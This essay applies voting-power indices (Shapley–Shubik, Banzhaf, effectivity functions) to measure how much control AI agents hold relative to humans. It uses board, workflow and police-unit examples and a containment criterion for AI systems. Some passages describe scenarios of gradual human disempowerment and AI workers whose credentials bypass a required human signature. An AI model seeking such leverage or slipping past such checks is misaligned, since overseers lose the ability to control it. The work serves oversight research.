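# Using voting-power indices to measure how much AI agents control relative to humans

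## The measurement question and the vocabulary of voting power

A power index is a number that measures how much one member of a decision-making body can affect its decisions. Political scientists and game theorists have computed such indices for legislatures, the United Nations Security Council and the Council of Ministers of the European Union. Computing one requires only a set of members and a rule for combining their choices, so in principle the method also applies to a body in which some members are AI agents, meaning AI systems that make decisions or take actions with some independence.

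The share of seats that AI agents hold on a board does not fully measure their control over its decisions, which also depends on the voting rule and on how members vote. Suppose five humans and four agents hold one vote each, so the agents have four ninths of the seats, about 44 per cent. If a motion needs five votes to pass, the humans can pass one that all four agents oppose. If it needs six, the humans can no longer pass anything by themselves, and the agents together can stop every motion. If the rule stays at five but the agents always vote together while the humans decide separately, the agents need only one human ally to carry or defeat a motion.

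### Players, coalitions and swings

The terms for describing such cases come from game theory. A committee of three members, a, b and c, is enough to illustrate them. Each member has one vote, and a motion needs two votes to pass.

A *player* is any person, AI agent or organisation whose participation can affect a decision. A *coalition* is any set of players, whether or not they have agreed to act together. Three players make eight coalitions, including the empty set and the full committee. A coalition is *winning* if its members can bring about the outcome by themselves and *losing* if they cannot. In the committee, the three pairs and the full committee are winning coalitions, and the single members and the empty set are losing ones. The *simple game* consists only of this list of winning and losing coalitions. It leaves out what the members want, whom they trust and how they usually vote,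 so theorists call power computed from it *a priori power*.

A *minimal winning coalition* is a winning coalition that would lose if any one member left. Each pair is minimal, but the full committee is not, because any two members can win without the third. A *swing* occurs when a player turns a losing coalition into a winning one by joining it. Member c has two swings, one on joining a alone and one on joining b alone. On its own c loses, and a and b together already win without c. So c's vote decides the outcome in two of the four possible combinations of the other members' votes. A *bloc* is a set of players who always vote the same way and so count as one player with their combined votes. If a and b form a bloc, they always win, and c has no swings despite holding a third of the votes.

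Votes can also differ in weight. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (Riker, 1964) gives an example in which a has 50 votes, b has 49, c has 1, and a simple majority decides. Player a needs either b or c to win, while b and c together have 50 votes, one short of a majority. Players b and c each have a single swing, which occurs when they join a alone, so b has no more power than c despite having 49 times as many votes. If c's vote is transferred to a, then a wins alone and b has no power, even though b still holds 49 per cent of the votes.

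Two families of index turn these facts into numbers. A player's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible orders of joining a coalition in which that player's arrival makes the coalition win. The scores sum to 1, and in the 50/49/1 body they are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. The *absolute Banzhaf measure* is the probability that a player's vote decides the outcome when every other player independently votes yes or no with equal chance. For each member of the equal committee it is one half. Dividing a player's swings by the total for all players gives the *normalised Banzhaf index*, which also sums to 1 across players. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) describes the two families as comparable but not equivalent, and the difference between them matters for the question about AI.

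### An idea invented several times

Researchers discovered these measures, forgot them and rediscovered them. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace this history back to Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787. Martin feared that each state's representatives would vote as a bloc, giving the large states more than their due share of power. He recognized that power differs from number of votes and made a rough attempt to measure power. His fear was largely unfounded, because with the thirteen states' actual numbers of seats, the blocs' power would have been almost exactly proportional to their size. Weight is sometimes a good guide to power, but one has to calculate the power to know when.

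Lionel Penrose, a British researcher in genetics and psychiatry, gave the first scientific treatment in 1946, with the new United Nations in mind. He assumed that the other voters vote at random, and he measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. In the committee of three, c loses only when both colleagues vote the other way, which happens one time in four. So c wins three times in four, and c's power is one quarter. That is half of c's chance of deciding the outcome, and Penrose stated that this relation holds in general. In 1952 he doubled his definition, which made it identical to what is now called the absolute Banzhaf measure. Hardly anyone took up his work, and Felsenthal and Machover suggest that this may be partly because the Cold War ended hopes of a world government.

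The mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik started instead from game theory. Shapley had published a "value" for cooperative games, in which players make binding agreements and divide what they win. Shapley and Shubik (1954) applied it to committees and to the United States Congress in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*. They worried that people who revise a voting system can build in a bias they neither intend nor notice.

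After the US Supreme Court ruled that each person's vote should, as far as possible, be worth the same as any other's, some proposed to comply by giving legislators from larger districts more votes. John Banzhaf, a lawyer, objected in 1965 that a legislator's power lies in the number of voting combinations in which that legislator can alter the result, and that this number need not be proportional to the legislator's votes. He had reinvented Penrose's main idea. James Coleman did much the same in 1971, apparently without knowing of Banzhaf, but he also distinguished a member's power to prevent action from the power to initiate it, and both from the power of the whole body to act. In 1980 the political theorist Brian Barry dismissed the normalised Banzhaf index as "a mere gimmick" and then proposed a measure of decisiveness that, in the a priori case, was Penrose's 1946 measure. Felsenthal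 and Machover acknowledge a partial reinvention of their own.

They think the forgetting did more harm than duplicated effort, because it led people to confuse two ideas of power. Penrose, Banzhaf and Coleman wanted to measure a player's influence over whether a proposal passes. Shapley's theory leads one to think of power as a player's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide. Coleman gave the main reason for keeping these ideas separate, which is that most collective decisions have their own consequences, and the winners cannot divide those among themselves. If the nine-seat board votes to close a factory, the closure also affects the members who opposed it and people with no seat. How much of the board's conduct the AI agents control is a question about influence, so using an index based on dividing a prize to answer it requires further argument.

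### Power over outcomes and power over persons

Voting indices are only one way to define power. Riker compared the Shapley–Shubik definition with four other formal definitions by social scientists. He applied all five to the same case, in which three participants have equal chances to influence the outcome and no chance to influence one another.

| Definition | What power is | Result in the three-person case |
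|---|---|---|
| Shapley and Shubik | A voter's share of the orderings in which that voter is pivotal | One third each |
| March | The ability to narrow the range of outcomes by one's own choice | Equal influence, with no number attached |
| Dahl | The change in the probability that B does something when A acts to bring it about | Zero for every pair |
| Cartwright | The greatest net force that one person can exert on another to comply | Zero for every pair |
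| Karlsson | The gap between the best and worst reward that one person can impose on another | Zero for every pair |

The first two definitions concern what happens. The other three concern what one person can do to another, and in this case nobody can do anything to anybody. Robert Dahl's version is the easiest to put numbers on. If a manager approves a purchase with probability 0.7 when an adviser recommends it and 0.2 when the adviser does not, the adviser's power over the manager in that matter is 0.5. If the manager would approve with probability 0.7 either way, it is zero. It can even be negative, when the manager rejects things out of spite because the adviser wants them, though an adviser who knows this can still get results by recommending the opposite. (John Harsanyi later extended Dahl's measure to take in what power costs.)

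An agent can have one kind of power without the other. One AI agent on the board may have a full vote but no influence over its colleagues, while another with no seat may write the briefing that the human members follow. A voting index computed for the nine seats gives the first agent a positive score and omits the second. Riker pointed out that one kind of power can even fall as the other rises, since a player who gains the ability to punish others may drive them into a coalition against it.

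He also concluded that power over outcomes cannot disappear from a system, because somebody has influence over decisions as long as they are made at all. This bears directly on comparisons between humans and AI agents. The Shapley–Shubik index reflects this because its scores always sum to 1, so if one player's score falls to zero, the others' scores rise by the same total amount. Power over persons has no fixed total and can be zero for every pair at once, as the table shows.

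If someone tracks the board for ten years with the Shapley–Shubik index, any fall in the humans' combined score will therefore appear as a gain for the agents, and vice versa. The index cannot show a change that leaves everybody with less influence. In the committee of three, for example, each member scores one third under both majority rule and unanimity. Yet the chance that a given member's vote decides the outcome drops from one half under majority rule to one quarter under unanimity, because the vote then matters only when both colleagues have said yes. Felsenthal and Machover count this among the serious objections to treating the Shapley–Shubik index as the only measure of voting power. The index measures how control is divided, and the absolute Banzhaf measure is better for measuring how much control each member has.

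The Shapley–Shubik index also assumes that only the player whose arrival completes the winning coalition gains anything. In an addendum, Riker returned to the 50/49/1 body and credited each player for every case in which Riker judged the player's action necessary. He counted six cases for a and four each for b and c, which gives shares of 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. (The counts match the number of orders, out of six, in which each player has arrived by the time the coalition wins.) To reach the index's figures of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, he had to assume that only the last arrival gains. That assumption is natural if the last arrival can dictate how the winners share a prize, but less so if everyone who helped pass the motion was needed.

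Riker admitted that his first impulse was to banish the word "power" from political science, but he settled for asking that each definition state what it means by a cause. Definitions of power over persons give something like a recipe, a way for A to get B to act. Riker wanted a full account of what an outcome depends on, so he preferred definitions in the spirit of the Shapley–Shubik index, though he regretted that it applied only to "committee-like situations". This limit also makes the index hard to apply to AI agents, because most of the places where they now work are not committees.

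### Why the question arises for AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, because AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in one function after another. On its account, people keep these three systems tied to human interests explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought to run. Both kinds of influence would weaken together, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice in time. The paper therefore calls for ways to detect and quantify the loss.

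Most of the metrics they propose are shares or volumes of activity. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI systems, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. For culture, they suggest the proportion of widely consumed content that humans create and the prevalence of close relationships between people and AI systems. Their political indicators include the complexity of legislation, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand it, and the role of AI in courts, policy-making and security forces. They also suggest tracking how effectively traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, which concerns power rather than activity.

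The share of activity that AI systems carry out is not a reliable measure of their ability to change outcomes. Suppose AI systems make 95 per cent of a company's purchasing decisions. If managers review those decisions and reverse the ones they dislike, the figure mostly describes who does the work. If the managers have lost the knowledge or the time to reverse anything, control has passed to the AI systems. A low share does not show that AI has little control, since an agent that makes one decision in a hundred may be making the one on which the others depend. Kulveit and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and their open research questions include how to tell AI that augments people from AI that displaces their influence.

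Activity shares are more practical because a statistician can estimate them from records, without a list of winning coalitions, which nobody has written for an economy. But analyzing coalitions can capture something that shares don't, including part of the implicit influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues most. They observe that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. Suppose a government needs 60 of its 100 police units to enforce a decree. If AI systems run 59 of the units, the human units can block the decree by refusing together. If AI systems take over one more unit, AI's share of policing rises by only one percentage point, but the AI units become a winning coalition and the human units can no longer block the decree.

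## Describing a shared environment as winning and losing coalitions

The police example assumed that any 60 of the 100 units could enforce the decree. A legislature writes such a threshold into its rules, but most places where people and AI agents work together have no such rule. To compute an index there, an analyst must first define the simple game, and the choices made in defining it can change the result more than the choice of index does.

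### The decision, the period and the players

An analyst needs a specific outcome to define winning coalitions, such as a payment leaving an account, which an observer can check. "Who controls the company?" has no winning coalitions because it does not specify an outcome. The analyst also has to decide where the outcome ends. If the nine-seat board votes to close a factory, the vote has nine players, but the closure itself has more because managers and contractors must carry it out and could fail to do so.

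An analyst can measure power over one known decision, or over a kind of decision before anyone knows which case will arise. *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004) calls the first *ex post* power and defines it as the sensitivity of the outcome to an individual player. Averaging this sensitivity over possible preferences, actions and procedures gives *ex ante* power, and the established indices are special cases of it. Suppose seven of the nine board members have committed to a motion that needs five votes. No single member can now change the result, so nobody has ex post power over it, although every member had some ex ante power.

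The period matters because some actions are reversible. Suppose an AI agent can buy shares overnight without approval and the staff can sell them in the morning. The agent alone is a winning coalition for the outcome "the firm buys the shares tonight" but a losing one for "the firm still holds the shares on Friday". A short period therefore tends to favour agents that act quickly, while a long one tends to favour people who can reverse the agents' actions or replace the agents. This difference disappears if the action is irreversible, such as sending money to a fraudster.

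The players are then all those whose participation can affect that outcome within that period. For example, an AI agent may be a player in the decision about tonight's purchase but not in the decision about next year's budget.

### What a coalition can force

For each set of players, the analyst next asks what it can bring about whatever the others do. In a yes/no vote a list of winning coalitions answers this. For environments with more than two outcomes, game theorists use an *effectivity function*, which assigns to each coalition the sets of outcomes into which it can force the result. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, gives the standard formal definition. A coalition C can enforce a set of outcomes X if its members have a joint plan that leads to an outcome in X for every combination of actions by the other players:

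X ∈ E(C) if and only if there is a plan s for C such that, for all actions t of the others, o(s, t) ∈ X

Here E(C) is the family of sets that C can enforce, and o is the rule that turns everyone's actions into an outcome. The coalition must choose its plan before it knows what the others will do, so a plan that works only if they cooperate does not count.

Suppose a company must choose one of three sites, A, B or C. An AI agent strikes one site, and a human manager picks from the other two. The agent can keep the outcome within any pair of sites by striking the third. The manager can do the same, because at least one site in any pair survives the strike. Neither can force a particular site alone, but together they can force any site. The effectivity function therefore gives them equal power, although the manager appears to make the decision. *On the Continuity of Representations of Effectivity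 Functions* adds that a coalition can force the outcome into each of its sets *separately*. The agent can guarantee "A or B" or guarantee "B or C", but it cannot guarantee both at once, since that would force B.

To apply a voting index here, one can pick a single event, such as "the company chooses A". Only the agent and the manager together can bring that about, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of one half. *Effectivity and Power* (Karos and Peters, 2018) defines a class of power indices directly on effectivity functions, for finite and infinite sets of alternatives, so there is no need to pick a single event. Unlike an index for simple games, these indices can take into account the issues under consideration. The paper applies the approach to the United States legislative system.

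What players can force also depends on what they know when they act. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails. If they move at the same time, neither can force the coins to match or force them to differ. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) describes how to model the case in which the second player sees the first player's move. The second player's strategy is then a rule that gives a reply to each possible move, so the second player can force either a match or a mismatch. An AI agent that reads its colleagues' decisions before making its own may therefore have more power than an identical agent that must decide at the same time as they do.

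Wang sorts coalitions by whether they can force an event and whether they can force its opposite. A coalition that can do both has *full control*, and one that can do neither has *full inability*. The remaining coalitions can force only the event or only its opposite. On the nine-seat board with a threshold of five, the five humans together have full control over whether a motion passes, and the four agents have full inability. With a threshold of six, each group can force only a motion's defeat.

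Wang proposes full inability as a criterion for containing AI systems. The system must be unable to force either a security breach or the absence of one, because, Wang argues, a system that alone can guarantee the absence of a breach has something to bargain with. A system that meets this criterion can still have influence. With the threshold at five, each AI agent's vote decides the motion whenever the other eight members split four to four. An effectivity function records only guarantees, while a voting index also counts cases where a player's choice matters. Someone checking a safety requirement needs the guarantees, but the index is better for comparing how much influence humans and agents have in ordinary use.

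### Decisions on a continuous scale

Budgets, prices and speed limits do not fit a yes/no vote. *Importance in Systems with Interval Decisions* (Kurz, 2018) extends both indices to cases where each player names a number between 0 and 1 and a rule combines the numbers into one. The rule must be continuous, and a player raising their number must never lower the result.

To extend the Shapley–Shubik index, Kurz lets the players announce their numbers one at a time, in every possible order. Each announcement narrows the range of results still possible, and a player's score is the average amount by which their announcements narrow it. For the Banzhaf index, Kurz fixes everybody else's number and measures how far a player can move the result by changing their own number from 0 to 1. The score is the average distance divided by the total for all players. Both calculations assume that all numbers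 are equally likely and independent of one another, though Kurz notes that one can adjust this. The two measures can give different scores. If the result is x₁x₂²x₃³, the extended Shapley–Shubik scores are about 0.24, 0.35 and 0.41, and the extended Banzhaf scores are 0.22, 0.33 and 0.44.

How closely a player's weight matches its influence depends on the decision rule. Kurz proves in *Influence in Systems with Convex Decisions*, an earlier version of the same work, that under a weighted average each player's score equals its weight on both measures. A weighted median behaves more like a vote. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 1, the fourth player's number is never the median, so that player has no influence and the other three have one third each. Kurz conjectures, without proof, that for weighted medians the extended Shapley–Shubik score always equals the ordinary index of the corresponding voting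 game. Calculations for all such games with up to nine players support this.

Suppose the nine-seat board sets a budget between 0 and 9 million dollars. If it takes the average of nine proposals, the four agents can always move the budget by 4 million, even when all five humans propose zero. If it takes the median, five humans who agree get exactly the figure they want. But if the humans propose 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 million, the agents can put the median anywhere between 1 and 8 million by all proposing the same figure. The agents therefore have no influence over the median when the humans agree, but more influence than they would have over the average when the humans are far apart. Every member scores one ninth under both rules, so the individual scores do not show this difference.

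### Workflows as simple games

Many AI agents work in processes that have steps rather than votes. Marino, van Binsbergen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Measures of Agentic Power for Organisational Workflow Structures*, turn such processes into simple games. They draw each workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens mark how far the process has got, and each step uses up tokens and produces new ones. They also list who can perform each step. A coalition wins if there is a path from the start to the goal on which every step has at least one member who can perform it.

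Researchers computed both voting indices for small workflows with three agents. For comparison, they devised a *usability index*, which measures how often an agent can act along the possible paths through a workflow. If several agents can perform a step, the index splits the credit for that step among them.

| Workflow | Who can perform the steps | Shapley–Shubik | Normalised Banzhaf | Usability |
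|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, even | Everyone, all three steps | 0.333 each | 0.333 each | 0.333 each |
| Sequence, bottleneck | Everyone the first two, only a1 the last | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.407, 0.296, 0.296 |
| Sequence, funnel | Everyone the first, a1 and a2 the second, only a1 the last | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.454, 0.343, 0.204 |
| Fork-join, skewed | Everyone the opening and closing steps, a1 and a2 one branch, only a3 the other | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.299, 0.299, 0.403 |

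Agent a1 scores 1.0 in both workflows because it can perform every step and therefore wins alone. If it were still the only agent able to perform the last step but could not perform the earlier ones, it would need a2 or a3, and its Shapley–Shubik index would fall to two thirds. The index would be the same if a1's exclusive step were the first instead of the last. Marino and colleagues regret that the voting indices do not distinguish the bottleneck from the funnel, but the two workflows have identical winning coalitions, so no index of a simple game could tell them apart.

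In a *fork-join* workflow, the process splits into two branches that must both finish. Suppose either of two AI workers can prepare a payment in one branch, but only a human can approve it in the other. The winning coalitions are the human with one worker and the human with both. The Shapley-Shubik index considers all six orders in which the three players can arrive. In the two orders where the human arrives first, the next worker to arrive completes a winning coalition. In the other four, at least one worker is already there, so the human completes it. The human scores 2/3 and each worker scores 1/6. The Banzhaf index counts swings, where a player makes a losing coalition win by joining it. The human has three swings, from joining either worker alone or both together, and each worker has one, from joining the human alone. The human therefore scores 3/5 and each worker scores 1/5.

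The workers' scores are low because each can replace the other, and adding a third worker would raise the human's score further. The human alone can stop a payment but cannot make one, and the workers can stop one only if both refuse. The human's score would stay at two thirds even if the human approved every payment without reading it, because the winning coalitions would not change.

Changing who can do what has a large effect:

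| Who can prepare a payment | Who can approve it | Human's Shapley–Shubik index | AI workers' combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI workers | Human only | 1 | 0 |
| AI workers only | Human only | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Human and AI workers | Everyone | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| AI workers only | Everyone | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the AI workers score zero even if they prepare every payment, because the human could prepare the payments without them. If the human then loses the skill to do so, the workers' combined index rises to one third, although nobody's daily tasks have changed. This resembles the loss of implicit influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

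Marino and colleagues also tested their measures on a model of table football, where the value of a coalition is its probability of scoring a goal instead of a win or loss. The ball starts in defence and moves forward one zone at a time, and a pass is more likely to succeed when more players occupy the next zone. They conclude from the voting indices that the attackers are the bottleneck, and their numbers support this for most formations. With four defenders, four midfielders and two attackers, each attacker has a Shapley–Shubik score of 0.224 and each defender 0.052. But with two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers, a defender scores 0.165 and an attacker 0.123, so scarcity in a position can count for more than closeness to the goal. Adding a second team that intercepts passes also changes the scores. In a side with four defenders, three midfielders and three attackers, an attacker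 scores slightly more than a midfielder when there is no opponent. Against a team with three defenders, five midfielders and two attackers, the midfielder scores 0.080 and the attacker 0.075.

The football result suggests that the method can capture opposition as well as cooperation if the model includes the opponents. Marino and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The number of coalitions doubles with each added agent, so the voting indices are unsuitable for the much larger processes of real organisations. The indices are also hard to apply when success depends on complex side effects in the environment and the model does not contain the goal. Whether a patient is well looked after, for example, is harder to mark on a diagram than whether a payment has left an account. The modelled agents also act whenever they can, whereas real agents may pursue aims that conflict with the organisation's.

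They chose to model practical ability and leave out institutional power, the authority that rules and offices confer. In the payment example, if company policy requires a human signature but the AI workers hold credentials that let them pay without one, each worker can complete the payment alone and the human's index is zero. The analyst should therefore list the winning coalitions from the system's actual access rights, and compute the indices for a separate game based on what the rules permit. A large gap between the two results would be worth reporting.

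### Owners, operators and tools

Analysts who count only the visible decision-makers as players can leave out powerful ones. König and Bräuninger (1997) criticised most power-index studies of the European Union for concentrating on member states in the Council of Ministers and ignoring the Council's interaction with the Commission and the Parliament.

The companies that own or operate AI agents are the easiest players to overlook. Suppose an operator can switch off both AI workers in the payment example. A winning coalition then needs the human, the operator and at least one worker. Each worker is decisive in only two of the 24 possible orders, when it arrives after the human and the operator but before the other worker. Each worker's Shapley–Shubik index is therefore 1/12, and the human and the operator have 5/12 each. Including the operator halves the workers' combined score, from one third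 to one sixth. It also lowers the score of the human who approves payments, so counting the operator in a single "human" total would hide a loss for the company's own staff.

The opposite error is to count a tool as a player. If the operator dictates everything the workers do, the workers have no choices of their own, so the only players are the operator and the human, with a score of one half each. This error doesn't show up in the calculation, because the indices can be computed for any set of things that can be present or absent. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) applies the same two indices to the components of technical systems, where a high score means that the system depends heavily on a part. Suppose a fixed software rule that rejects invoices above 10,000 dollars replaces the human who approves payments. If the rule were counted as a player, it would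 get the human's score of two thirds, even though the person who set the limit made the choice.

A system can reasonably be counted as a player if it has at least two courses of action open to it and no other player has settled in advance which one it will take. Under the definition of an effectivity function, a system with only one possible action adds nothing to what any coalition can force. Whether an AI agent counts as a player often depends on the period considered. An operator who cannot review an agent's choices during an afternoon may be able to rewrite its instructions within a month, so the same agent can be a player in decisions made that afternoon but closer to a tool in decisions made over the month.

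### Weighting decisions by their stakes

An organisation makes many kinds of decision, and AI agents may control some of them completely and others hardly at all. One way to combine them is a weighted average. If s is the AI agents' combined index for one kind of decision and w is the weight of that kind, with the weights summing to 1, then the total is

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Suppose a company makes three kinds of decisions in a year. One AI agent places small reorders on its own, the payment workflow governs supplier contracts, and the nine-seat board votes on investments. Each agent counts as a separate player.

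| Kind of decision | Number per year | Value of each | AI agents' combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders | 900 | $1,000 | 1 |
| Supplier contracts | 90 | $100,000 | 1/3 |
| Board investments | 10 | $9 million | 4/9 |

If every decision counts equally, the reorders dominate and the agents' total is 0.93. If each decision counts in proportion to its value, the total is 0.44. Suppose the five human board members also vote once a year, without the agents, on whether to keep using AI agents. The agents' index for that vote is zero. If the analyst gives that vote half the total weight and divides the other half by value as before, the agents' total falls to 0.22.

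All three figures describe the same company. T is an average, so depending on the weights it can fall anywhere from the lowest index in the list to the highest, here from 0 to 1. An analyst should therefore choose the weights before computing the indices and publish the index for each kind of decision alongside the total. For a hospital or a police force, the number of people affected or the time it would take to reverse the decision may be a more appropriate measure of stakes than money.

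Weighting decisions by value also assumes that small decisions don't add up to large ones. An agent that can place 1,000-dollar reorders without approval could place a hundred with one supplier and spend as much as a contract that needs a human signature. If nothing prevents this, the relevant outcome is "the company spends 100,000 dollars with this supplier this month", and the agent is a winning coalition by itself for that outcome.

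## Calculating the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices

Once an analyst has listed the winning coalitions, they can calculate both indices from each player's swings. The indices differ in how much weight they give each swing.

Let n be the number of players. For any coalition S, let s be the number of its members, and let v(S) be 1 if S wins and 0 if it loses. The Shapley–Shubik index of player i is

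φᵢ = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sign Σ means adding up the results for every coalition S that does not contain i, including the empty one. S ∪ {i} is the coalition S after i joins. The second bracket equals 1 if i's joining is a swing and 0 otherwise. An exclamation mark stands for a factorial, so 4! is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and 0! is 1 by convention. The players can arrive in n! orders. In s!(n − s − 1)! of these, the members of S arrive first, i comes next and everyone else follows. The first bracket is therefore the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

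The absolute Banzhaf measure gives every coalition the same weight:

βᵢ′ = Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

βᵢ′ is the fraction of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible coalitions of the other players that i can turn from losing to winning by joining. Dividing βᵢ′ by the sum of all players' measures gives the normalised Banzhaf index. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to using such indices to explain the outputs of AI models, points out that how an index weights coalitions reflects an assumption about which ones are more likely or more relevant.

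### Why 49 votes can equal one

Suppose the three voters in Riker's 50/49/1 example are shareholders in a company: an AI-run fund with 50 votes, a human-run fund with 49 and an individual with 1. A motion needs 51 votes to pass. The AI-run fund has three swings, because its votes are decisive when it joins the human-run fund, the individual or both. The human-run fund and the individual have one swing each, which occurs when either joins the AI-run fund without the other.

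With three players, a swing has a Shapley–Shubik weight of 1!1!/3! = 1/6 when the player joins one other player, and 2!0!/3! = 1/3 when it joins both. Every swing has a weight of 1/4 in the Banzhaf measure.

| Player | Votes | Swings | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run fund | 50 | 3 | 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3 | 3/4 | 0.6 |
| Human fund | 49 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.2 |
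| Individual | 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0.2 |

The human fund has 48 more votes than the individual but no more power, because the AI-run fund needs only one more vote to win and either of them can supply it. If the human fund and the individual swapped holdings, the winning coalitions and every index would stay the same. The payment workflow, in which one human approves and either of two AI workers prepares, has winning coalitions of the same form, so its scores match.

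A small change in the rule can break this equality. If a motion needs 52 votes, the individual can no longer help anyone win and has no power, while each fund has a Shapley–Shubik index of one half.

Suppose all nine members of the board vote separately and a motion needs five votes. A member then has a swing exactly when four of the other eight vote yes, which can happen in 70 ways. Each of these coalitions has a Shapley–Shubik weight of 4!4!/9! = 1/630, so each member's index is 70/630, or 1/9. The absolute Banzhaf measure is 70/256, about 0.27.

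| Votes needed | Shapley–Shubik, each member | Absolute Banzhaf, each member | Chance that a motion passes if everyone votes at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/9 | 70/256 = 0.273 | 0.500 |
| 6 | 1/9 | 56/256 = 0.219 | 0.254 |
| 9 | 1/9 | 1/256 = 0.004 | 0.002 |

### Axioms

One could weight swings in many other ways. To justify a particular index, theorists list properties, called axioms, that a good index should have, then prove that only that index has them all. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) clearly states the main axioms.

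| Axiom | What it requires | Shapley–Shubik | Absolute Banzhaf | Normalised Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The players' scores sum to 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal treatment | Players with interchangeable roles get the same score | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Null player | A player with no swings scores zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transfer | Adding the same winning coalitions to any two games changes the scores by the same amounts | Yes | Yes | No |
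| Self-duality | A player's score is the same whether one counts coalitions that can pass a motion or coalitions that can block one | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The three shareholders illustrate transfer. Suppose a motion needs all of them, so each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/3. A new rule then lets the two funds pass motions without the individual. Each fund gains 1/6 and the individual loses 1/3. Suppose instead that the AI-run fund and the individual could already pass motions together, so each had 1/2 and the human fund had 0. The new rule gives the AI-run fund 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, so again each fund gains 1/6 and the individual loses 1/3. Under the normalised Banzhaf index, the change depends on the old rule. The AI-run fund gains 1/6 if the old rule was unanimity, but only 1/10 if the fund could already win with the individual.

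Pradeep Dubey proved in 1975 that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only one that satisfies efficiency, equal treatment, null player and transfer. A later proof by Einy and Haimanko, in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, helps to show where the two indices differ. The proof uses transfer, null player and symmetry, the property that relabelling the players only relabels their scores. Any index with these properties must be a weighted count of swings, and the weight of a swing can depend only on s, the number of players already in the coalition.

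Efficiency then determines the weights. In a body of n equal voters where a motion needs s + 1 votes, symmetry and efficiency give each voter a score of 1/n. Each voter has as many swings as there are ways to choose s colleagues from the other n − 1, so the weight of one swing is 1/n divided by that number, or s!(n − s − 1)!/n!. If the scores must instead sum to the total number of swings divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹, each swing has a weight of 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which gives the absolute Banzhaf measure. This requirement is less persuasive than the other axioms because it nearly restates the measure's definition. *Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf Indices Revisited* (2001) uses more transparent axioms, and its characterizations of the two indices also differ in only one axiom.

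Efficiency makes sense if power is a share of a fixed prize. If power is influence, its total has no obvious reason to stay the same when the rules change. Einy and Haimanko still derive the Shapley–Shubik index after replacing efficiency with a weaker *gain-loss* axiom and slightly strengthening the null player axiom. Under gain-loss, no change in the rules can increase one player's power without reducing someone else's. This is still a substantial assumption, and the absolute Banzhaf measure violates it. When a committee of three moves from unanimity to majority rule, every member's measure doubles. Anyone who thinks that humans and AI agents can gain influence together should reject gain-loss.

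Shapley and Shubik claimed in 1954 that any other way of assigning power would lead to logical inconsistency. Felsenthal and Machover say this is false. The uniqueness proof that Shapley and Shubik cited covers the class of all cooperative games and does not carry over to simple games. Dubey's proof does apply to simple games, but it assumes the transfer axiom, which Felsenthal and Machover do not think a measure of voting power has to satisfy.

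Abe shows that if self-duality is assumed, transfer needs to be assumed only for games in which no player has a veto. Self-duality is awkward for comparing humans with AI agents, however. If a motion on the nine-seat board needs six votes, any four members can block it. Self-duality requires each member to have the same power under this rule as under one that lets any four members pass a motion. Each member's absolute Banzhaf measure is 56/256 under both rules, but the four agents can only block motions under the six-vote rule, whereas under the four-vote rule they can pass them without any human's consent.

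James Coleman's measures distinguish these cases. A member's power to prevent action is the probability that their vote was necessary, given that the motion passed. Their power to initiate action is the probability that switching their vote would have passed the motion, given that it failed. When six votes are needed, each member scores 0.43 for preventing action and 0.15 for initiating it. When four are needed, the two scores are reversed.

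### Two models of voting

The weights can also come from assumptions about how people vote. Leech (1989), in *Power Indices and Probabilistic Voting Assumptions*, sets out an argument that Philip Straffin had published in 1977. Suppose that on each issue every player votes yes with some probability. Straffin's *homogeneity* assumption is that all players share one probability p, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The chance that exactly the members of S vote yes, out of everyone except i, is then pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹. Averaging this over all values of p gives

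∫₀¹ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ⁻¹ dp = s!(n − s − 1)! / n!

This is the Shapley–Shubik weight. Under Straffin's *independence* assumption, each player's probability is a separate random number between 0 and 1. These numbers average one half, so every coalition of the other players forms with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is the Banzhaf weight.

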